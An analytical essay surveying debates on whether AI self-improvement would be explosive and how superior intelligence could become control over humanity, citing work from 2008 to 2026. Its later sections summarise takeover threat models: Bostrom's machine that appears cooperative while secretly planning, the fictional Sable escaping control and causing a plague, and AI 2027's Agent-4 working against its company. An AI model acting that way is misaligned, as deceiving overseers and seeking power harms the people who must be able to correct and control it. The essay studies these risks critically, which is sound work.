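A machine with every reason to resist its makers would pose little threat if it could do no more than they can. So the scenario also needs premise 2, that self-improvement would carry machines far beyond human ability. I. J. Good's argument for this premise assumed that the designers' skill would keep up with the difficulty of designing the next machine. Since 2008 people have debated that assumption, first with analogies, then with explicit premises and equations, and in 2026 with data from inside the AI companies.

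### A chain reaction or a growing economy

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Both expected machines to exceed human ability, but they disagreed about how fast this would happen and whether a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to Enrico Fermi's atomic pile in Chicago in 1942. Each atom that splits in a pile releases neutrons that may split others. If each split causes less than one more on average, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's pile, each split came to cause about 1.0006 more, and the output doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought an AI improving its own design would cross a similar threshold once each improvement led, on average, to more than one further improvement. It might then go from unimpressive to overwhelming in weeks or hours, inside one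 project, before anyone could copy it. He also argued from evolution that a modest change in design can make a huge difference to ability, since a human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same plan, yet only humans build rockets.

Hanson estimated from economic history that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. He thought machine intelligence might cause another jump of that size, which would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But no single tribe or firm had kept the gains from the earlier jumps to itself, because ideas spread and people traded. He expected intelligence to come from a large amount of accumulated knowledge rather than a few deep insights about design, so a project that cut itself off from everyone else would lose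 more than it gained.

Hanson's predictions about concentration have held up better. In 2026 several companies have models of similar strength, and all of these models depend on enormous amounts of data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, pairing each year's published design with each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

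Yudkowsky's view on simplicity has held up better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes modern AI methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from one fairly simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. Hanson's point about leaks may not last, because a company whose AI does most of its research could keep its results secret more easily than one that employs thousands of people who change jobs.

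### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's three sentences into an argument whose steps other philosophers could challenge one at a time. He used "AI" for a machine at the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
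2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He supported the claim about AI by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. The step to AI+ requires what he called an extendible method, one that people can improve to get better results. Having a baby produces human-level intelligence, but putting more effort into it does not produce a more intelligent baby. Designers can usually extend programming and training by improving the program or training it for longer.

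The step to AI++ depends on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people build a machine 10% more capable than themselves, and each machine builds another 10% more capable than itself, ability doubles in a little over seven generations and rises tenfold in about twenty-four. But if each generation's percentage gain is half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), machines could keep improving forever and never become more than about 21% more capable than people. The meaning of "10% more intelligent" is also unclear, since no one has a scale of intelligence on which percentages make sense.

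Chalmers called anything that would stop the process a defeater, and he discussed several kinds. There might be a ceiling on intelligence, or diminishing returns of the sort just described. Machines might become superb at designing AI but remain poor at the other things people care about. A war or a shortage of resources might interrupt the work. People, or the machines, might also decide not to continue. Chalmers thought this last kind was the most likely to matter. For example, an AI might refuse to build a successor if it could not be sure that the successor would share its goals.

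### Recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom put the question as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. At first people supply nearly all the effort. The system begins to supply most of it at a point Bostrom called the crossover, and from then on every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant and faster than exponentially when it falls.

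Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting days or months more likely than one lasting decades, partly because AI systems might be easy to improve around the human level. A system might lack only one insight, and once someone found it, the system could read the whole internet and run on far more hardware.

The ratio shows that an AI might put great effort into improving itself and still improve slowly. But it can't be used to predict how fast an AI would improve unless someone can measure recalcitrance independently. Otherwise, recalcitrance is just whatever number makes the equation balance.

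### The growth model

Economists have a way of measuring something similar. Their models of innovation treat technology as the product of research, and writers on AI have borrowed them. Let A be the level of AI software, for example how much a program can do with a fixed amount of computing. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = k L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>−β</sup>

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, every time the software becomes four times as good, the same researchers improve it at half the previous percentage rate.

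While the researchers are human, L depends on how many people companies hire. If AI does the research, L rises with the quality of the AI. In the simplest case L is proportional to A, and substituting A for L gives

growth rate of A ∝ A<sup>λ−β</sup>

As A increases, its growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>−(λ−β)</sup> times as long. Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last if λ−β = 0.5, and about 1.41 times as long if λ−β = −0.5. If the first doubling takes a year, the two cases run as follows.

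| Doubling of A | λ−β = 0.5 | λ−β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 24 months |
| 4th | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| 5th | 3 months | 48 months |
| First ten, in total | 3.3 years | 75 years |

Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. In the faster case, the formula gives infinite A after about 3.4 years, so some limit the formula leaves out must take over before then. In the slower case, AI does all the research and improves itself forever, but there is no explosion. If λ equals β, every doubling takes a year.

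### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. When research labour and software both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research labour.

Researchers know the software half of that ratio better than the labour half. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects other estimates of about 6 and 7½ months. Halving every 8 months means A doubles 1.5 times a year. If research effort doubled every year over the same period, r is 1.5 and self-improvement would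 accelerate, but if it doubled every six months, r is 0.75 and self-improvement would slow down. Nobody has a good count of research effort, because it has to cover people of very different ability in many companies and universities.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reviewed evidence of this kind and concluded that r for AI software could well be above 1, so progress might accelerate even if nobody made any more chips. In a companion paper, Davidson and Houlden treated values from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, with a middle value of about 1.2. After allowing for limits on how good software can get, they estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

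The range for r includes both columns of the table, so these estimates neither support Good's "unquestionably" nor rule out an explosion. Even the optimistic estimates of r mostly imply a burst that produces some years' worth of progress and then fades, because r should fall as the software approaches its limits.

### Whether computing power and experiments hold it back

The model so far has only one input, labour. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing the chips that once served a thousand human researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

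A more realistic model includes computing as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the research input is the square root of labour times the square root of computing. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, as in the faster case above, and computing fixed, the research input rises only as A<sup>0.5</sup>. The growth rate then varies as A<sup>0.5−0.5</sup>, which is constant, so software keeps doubling every year instead of accelerating.

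Eth and Davidson mainly answer that better software also makes experiments need less computing. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments once A has doubled, the effective supply of computing rises in proportion to A, the research input does so again too, and the acceleration returns. AI researchers might also choose better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small models. Critics reply that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so the experiments that count are those at the largest scale. These keep getting bigger, so efficiency gains don't let researchers run more of them.

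In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour can substitute for computing in AI research, using data on staff and computing at four leading AI companies. In one version of their model, labour substituted easily for computing. In another, which focused on the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, labour hardly substituted at all. They could not determine from the data which version was right, and the answer depends on how far lessons from small experiments carry over to larger ones.

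Tasks that AI cannot do impose a similar limit. Even if AI did nine tenths of the research work instantly, research would go at most ten times as fast if people still had to do the remaining tenth at their old speed.

### Thorstad's case against

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) disputes the strong claim that self-improving machines will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond humans. He argues that such growth would be so unusual that the claim needs very strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom do not supply it.

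The most obvious reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad cites the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of chip density, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that growth tends to stall at the slowest step, such as experiments or manufacturing, and that chips will run into physical limits on size, energy and heat.

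The chip example fits his argument poorly. Over the four decades, chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7% a year, which makes r about 5, far above the threshold. Chip research did get much harder, but chips improved so much faster than the effort grew that progress would have exploded if the chips themselves had been doing the research. For the US economy as a whole, the same economists' figures give an r of about one third, far below the threshold. "Ideas are getting harder to find" is true in both cases, so it does not establish whether r is above or below the threshold.

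Thorstad is right that physical limits prevent growth from continuing forever, but they matter less for the next few doublings, especially in software. By one common estimate, a human brain does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or about 10<sup>24</sup> by the age of thirty. In 2025, companies were using more than a hundred times that to train their largest models. People learn a great deal with much less computation, which suggests that software has room to improve, though evolution had already supplied part of their ability at birth.

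The hardest objection to answer concerns what A measures. Thorstad points out that exponential increases in computing have often brought only steady, linear improvements in performance at chess, weather forecasting and protein folding. If ability rises by one step each time A doubles, the thousandfold increase in A in the table's explosive column amounts to ten steps of ability in a little over three years. The growth model cannot be used to determine whether ten steps lead to something like a very good research team or to something that no human institution could resist. One reply is that the scale is partly a matter of choice. In chess ratings, each gain of a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed amount, so a player who gains 400 points several times over becomes unbeatable in practice even if the graph of their rating is a straight line.

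A defender can also give up the strong claim, since some versions of the scenario don't need premise 2. Thorstad's arguments make a sudden leap to a godlike machine look improbable, but they are much weaker against the possibility of a million copies of a machine moderately better than the best people at most tasks.

### Abilities beyond any human's

By the end of 2026 AI had solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Live Science (2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a fluid under a smooth outside force. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI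 released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that no formula-like procedure can compute the permanent of a matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size.

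These results show superhuman ability in mathematics, in that machines did what no human had managed, and they support premise 1 for at least one demanding field. Part of the advantage was quantity. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, about 440 years of full-time human work, which no team of people could have done in four days. The origin of the Navier–Stokes method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work by him and a researcher at Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

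Neither proof is evidence of self-improvement, because proving a theorem does not change the system that proves it. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a proof checker can immediately verify whether an argument is valid, whereas testing a new training method requires training a model with it.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring ordinary work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

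That rise is very fast and covers a broad range of work. But the standard is a competent professional, not the best person in the world, and the best agent still fell short of it on nearly three projects in five. Two scores are also too few to show whether progress was speeding up, which would take at least three. And percentages of this kind tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, even when the underlying ability improves at a constant pace.

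### Whether progress has sped up

The most striking evidence of acceleration comes from OpenAI. Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, which comes later, it is rewarded for doing tasks well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

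Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

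Human work may explain most of the apparent acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the line is unusually flat before February and unusually steep after it, and the ratio of the slopes exaggerates any change in the underlying pace. The data fit this account, since *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts, while noting that the sample of code was small.

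Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability, so a sevenfold acceleration in predicting text is not a sevenfold acceleration in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their scores on a general index of capability as 127 and 149, a difference that came largely from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss of Anthropic's models does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Indices of what finished models can do show no break in 2026 like the one in the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the gap between loss and measured capability, which is that models differ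 in how well they use a longer output.

The best estimate for ability itself is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. METR staff worked inside the company from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that Anthropic's scores on its version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check much of this.

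So progress probably did speed up in 2026, at least at some companies. But one good idea can also speed up progress, and it had sped up before, when AI could do little research. The research group Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

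### Whether the improvement sustains itself

Evidence that improvement had become self-sustaining would be that each doubling of A took no longer than the last while the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. No figure from 2026 meets that test, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both expanding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company's computing supply had grown significantly since 2025.

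The companies can show that AI does a growing amount of the work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, up from less than one until June. An hour of agent time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's, so this ratio can't be read as AI's share of the research. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

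OpenAI's update in November showed similarly uneven results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these internal results with forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, agents were forecast to complete tasks 33 times as long as those they completed at OpenAI. Real research is messier than a benchmark, and people still have to step in to handle the messy parts.

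Counting code, like counting hours, can overstate gains in research. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. An entry in METR's research *Notes* (2026) summarises Thomas Kwa's argument that, on standard economic assumptions, this would make individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. The estimated gain is much smaller than the increase in code because code was only one of the things limiting the researchers.

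METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If progress was running at 1.9 times its old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. This is evidence that a feedback loop exists, but not yet that it is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more people and more chips.

The increase may have another cause. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about a factor of two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Progress at each company was roughly steady before and after its speed-up. Nobody credits AI agents with the speed-up at OpenAI, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough, so Anthropic's may have been the same one-time gain from training models to reason, a year later. METR agrees that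 causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, the figure of 80% is much too high.

A one-time gain leaves a steeper but straight line, whereas a strong feedback loop should bend it upwards again as the AI improves, without a new human discovery to explain it. A year of data at the new pace is too little to tell which explanation is right. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until something like that exists, people do too much of the research for L to rise in proportion to A, and whether r is above or below 1 will have only a small effect on how fast AI improves.

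## How superior intelligence could become control over humanity, in arguments since 2014

Premise 4, that the machine's abilities would let it override humans, needs its own argument because a machine could be more intelligent than every human and still have no power over anyone. Countries rarely choose their most intelligent citizens to rule them, and intelligence alone does not free a prisoner. The best-known argument for the premise compares humans with gorillas.

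### The gorilla comparison

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people do. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, attributed this to a few abilities that human brains have and other animals' brains lack. He inferred that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on machines with better brains than ours. Stuart Russell remarked in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably wish they hadn't.

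In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. Gorillas lost power in this sense, although nobody set out to rule them. People wanted farmland, timber and minerals, and the gorillas could not stop them.

However, this is only one case. AI Impacts rates the argument as somewhat suggestive but invalid as it stands, because more intelligent animals aren't generally more dominant. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the example of chimpanzees and leopards, which share some forests. Chimpanzees are probably cleverer, but leopards hunt them. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, reproduces a related objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He argues that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, but the earlier growth brought no comparable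 gain in power, so a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse.

Human history also suggests that large brains alone did not make people dominant. People have had brains about as large as ours for some 300,000 years, and for most of that time they lived in small, scattered bands. They became dominant as they accumulated knowledge and more of them shared it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People make it edible by leaching and toasting it. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years, so a clever newcomer who skipped the tedious steps would notice nothing wrong until much later.

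*The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces this accumulation of knowledge to how hunter-gatherers move between camps and cooperate with people outside their families. The human body matters too, since a dolphin with a human mind could not light a fire. According to *Limits to Learning*, the traits that evolved alongside culture include the visible whites of human eyes, which help a learner see what a teacher is looking at.

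Vinding (2020) concludes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the gap between humans and chimpanzees cannot occur a second time. Humans acquired symbolic language and cumulative technology, which chimpanzees lacked, but a superintelligence would face humans, who already have both.

These objections refute the idea that a better individual brain is enough, but they are less reassuring about machines. A language model learns from vast amounts of human writing, so it starts with much of the culture that people took thousands of generations to build. It can also be copied many times, and copies that share a goal should cooperate more easily than people do. The main thing it lacks is a body. Vinding's point also doesn't rule out large differences of degree, since the peoples whom European empires conquered had language and technology too.

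Bostrom points out that humans have one advantage gorillas never had, because we decide what to build and so make the first move.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls enough superiority to take over the world a "decisive strategic advantage." Whether an AI has one depends on its opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A superintelligence surrounded by near-equals would not have such an advantage, however far it surpassed humans.

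Bostrom lists six abilities that would be especially useful for gaining control:

| Ability | What a machine could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Taking over computers, money and infrastructure |
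| Technology research | Developing weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for everything else |

He calls one of these a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. Being a better hacker than any person falls far short of that. A machine need not start with all six, because some can produce others. For example, a machine that was very good at AI research could give itself better social skills.

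In Bostrom's takeover scenario, a machine that directs its own improvement secretly makes plans while appearing cooperative, and acts openly only once it expects to win. This raises the worry that a machine might behave well only until it is strong enough to take over. If so, years of good behaviour from weak machines would be little evidence of how strong ones would behave.

In the comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, another post from the reading group, participants discussed how large a lead a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to gain a decisive advantage. One argued that the team would not have to outproduce everyone else, since controlling the main armies might be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered that even if the team became 10,000 times as productive, it would have only a modest fraction of world output. That would be $10 trillion, about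 an eighth of the world economy at the time. He also thought governments would be more likely to seize such a firm's assets than to let it seize theirs. He expected a decisive advantage mainly if abilities jumped rapidly and took the world by surprise.

The same discussion considered the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Critics replied that the Spaniards were helped by European diseases and many thousands of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, answered that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. This is a good answer to the objection that an AI would have to fight all of humanity at once, but it also means that the AI's success would depend on how divided people were and whether one side trusted it.

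People could also hold such an advantage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first state or company to build superintelligence could disable its rivals' defences using few resources. Those who expect extinction largely agree about how powerful the technology would be, but disagree that its owners could keep control of it.

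Humanity could lose its place even if no machine ever had a decisive strategic advantage. A machine might destroy both civilization and itself in an attack, or people might hand control to many machines, none of which could have taken it.

### Sudden takeover

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose exactly what goals the systems end up with. A superintelligence would probably have strange goals that keeping humans alive would not advance, and it would have instrumental reasons to remove anyone who might interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose a conflict with it.

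The book illustrates this with a fictional AI named Sable. It escapes its company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and causes a plague that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Robots gradually take over the work until Sable no longer needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict these particular events. They compare the situation to playing against the best chess program, which anyone can expect to win without being able to predict its moves.

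A stronger chess player usually wins because both sides start with the same pieces. The best chess program would lose to a competent amateur if it started with only a king and pawns. Critics of the takeover argument mostly say that a new superintelligence would start with very few resources, and the comparison with chess does not address that objection.

This account needs self-direction in the strongest sense, because the machine has to keep its strange goals when people try to change them.

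### A race between companies and states

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a scenario in which people give AI most of its power. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models and stays a few months behind. OpenBrain's staff then find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and the company must decide whether to stop using it.

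The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing to China. Agent-4's successor gains the government's trust and receives a role in both the military and a rapidly growing robot economy. It makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart and kills nearly everyone once people are in the way. In the other, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems that people can understand better. Humans keep control, but a small committee has an alarming amount of it.

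This is a detailed version of Maxwell Cade's 1966 argument that rival governments would put machines in power because each feared the others. It describes how the machine would gain the means to act, which Yudkowsky and Soares's chess comparison takes for granted. The detail makes it weaker as a forecast, because a story with dozens of specific steps is less likely to come true than any one of them. The general mechanism could still operate even if every date were wrong. It would fail if the rivals could verify an agreement to slow down, or if the staff who found the evidence could stop the project.

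Delegating this much requires only that the machines can work without step-by-step instructions. The ending in which humanity dies also requires the machines to have final goals that humans did not want. In the other ending, which doesn't require such goals, the danger comes from the committee.

### Slow loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control without a takeover. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people, for example as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and fights the wars, and its owners pay most of the taxes, those institutions have less reason to serve ordinary people.

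The changes would reinforce one another. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. The government then depends more on revenue from AI companies and listens to them more closely, so it writes rules that favor further automation. People who object have less money and less ability to strike. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because their rulers don't need citizens' taxes and have often felt free to ignore the public.

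One objection is that people would still own the machines and have votes. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that property and elections depend on courts, police and officials, who might eventually be machines too. But pensioners and disabled people in many countries keep their rights without doing paid work, so economic usefulness can't be the only thing that protects people. It is much less certain that those rights would last if almost nobody worked, because today's pensioners have children and neighbours with jobs.

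This account is the closest of the three to Samuel Butler's, and it needs self-direction only in the weakest sense, since every machine could do exactly what its owner asked. In one respect, this makes the outcome harder to prevent. A perfect method for giving machines the right goals would stop Sable, but companies and governments could still use obedient machines to replace people.

### Dependence on human industry

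In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI could not by itself cause human extinction in any of the ways extinctions have happened before. One species usually destroys another by competing for resources, by overhunting, or by changing the climate or habitat. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy and chips. It can't physically hunt anyone, and people decide how much carbon it emits.

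A superintelligence would need fully automated mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centres, and the supply chains that connect them, before it could do without humans. Until then, Richards and colleagues argue, it would protect people much as people should protect the plants that make their oxygen. Each major step towards automation would also give people a chance to see the danger growing and intervene.

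Butler made the same argument about kindness in 1863, and saw that it would stop holding once machines could reproduce. A superintelligence that understood its dependence on humans would have this reason to cooperate only until the automated industry was finished. In the essay's own biological example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. If plants can do that, a machine could do it without superior intelligence or any wish to harm.

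The essay does make a takeover within days or weeks look implausible. Sable and Agent-4's successor both have to wait for robots, and during that wait people could notice what was happening. They might not act, though, because at each checkpoint somebody would be making money from the next step. A machine might also persuade people to build what it needed. Richards and colleagues propose to counter this with better AI literacy and software like that used against phishing. Those measures make sense against today's scams, but nobody knows how well they would work against a superhuman persuader.

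The essay also predicted that robotics probably would not advance nearly as fast as AI, because software is much easier to copy and improve. Mercedes-Benz has tested humanoid robots to move parts in its factories, but a trial is far short of an automated supply chain, which would need very high reliability. If each step in a job succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, a twenty-step job would succeed only about 36% of the time.

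Robots might lag less than the essay predicts if general-purpose AI models learn to control them. Some software progress would then carry over to robots, but it would not improve motors or batteries or make chip factories faster to build.

### The slow spread of technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI would change the world over decades. They treat inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and adopting those products as separate steps. Electric motors were available for decades before they made factories much more productive, because owners had to rebuild the factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially where mistakes can kill people and regulators demand proof of safety.

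Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that humans became powerful by using technology and will be able to use AI in the same way. Some tasks may leave little room for superhuman performance. They doubt, for example, that AI will greatly outdo trained people at forecasting political events, because such events depend heavily on chance. Companies can limit a system's permissions, monitor it, and install automatic shutoffs. They have an incentive to do so because customers and regulators punish products that cause accidents.

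This is a strong argument that the whole economy won't change suddenly, but a weaker one against *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose scenario can unfold as slowly as AI is adopted. The incentives for caution also work best when accidents are frequent and small enough to learn from, because a company learns little in advance about a failure that happens only once.

Computer security is an important exception to both kinds of delay, because breaking into a computer requires neither a new factory nor the victim's decision to adopt anything. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. It restricted access because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones.

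By the company's account, one of Bostrom's six abilities improved abruptly, in a field where software alone can do damage. This counts against the view that slow adoption will always give people time. But a large improvement over earlier models is very far from exceeding the rest of civilization combined. The model's makers also let defenders use it first, which gives them time to repair some important programs, though many organizations are slow to install available repairs.

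### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith tried to quantify the argument by estimating the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true. The report concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help them, and outperform people at tasks that bring power.

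| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
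| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's combined estimate was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in a note added in 2022. The first two premises look more likely now than they did in 2021 because companies already delegate so much work to AI agents. Treating both as certain and keeping the other probabilities the same raises the original estimate to 9.9%.

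Carlsmith's argument requires less self-direction than Yudkowsky and Soares's. The systems must seek power as a means to another goal, but that goal could be a task that people had specified badly. Carlsmith also treats the step from intelligence to control as a separate premise, premise 5. His 40% estimate for that premise implies that humanity would more likely than not contain the problem, even after a trillion dollars of damage.

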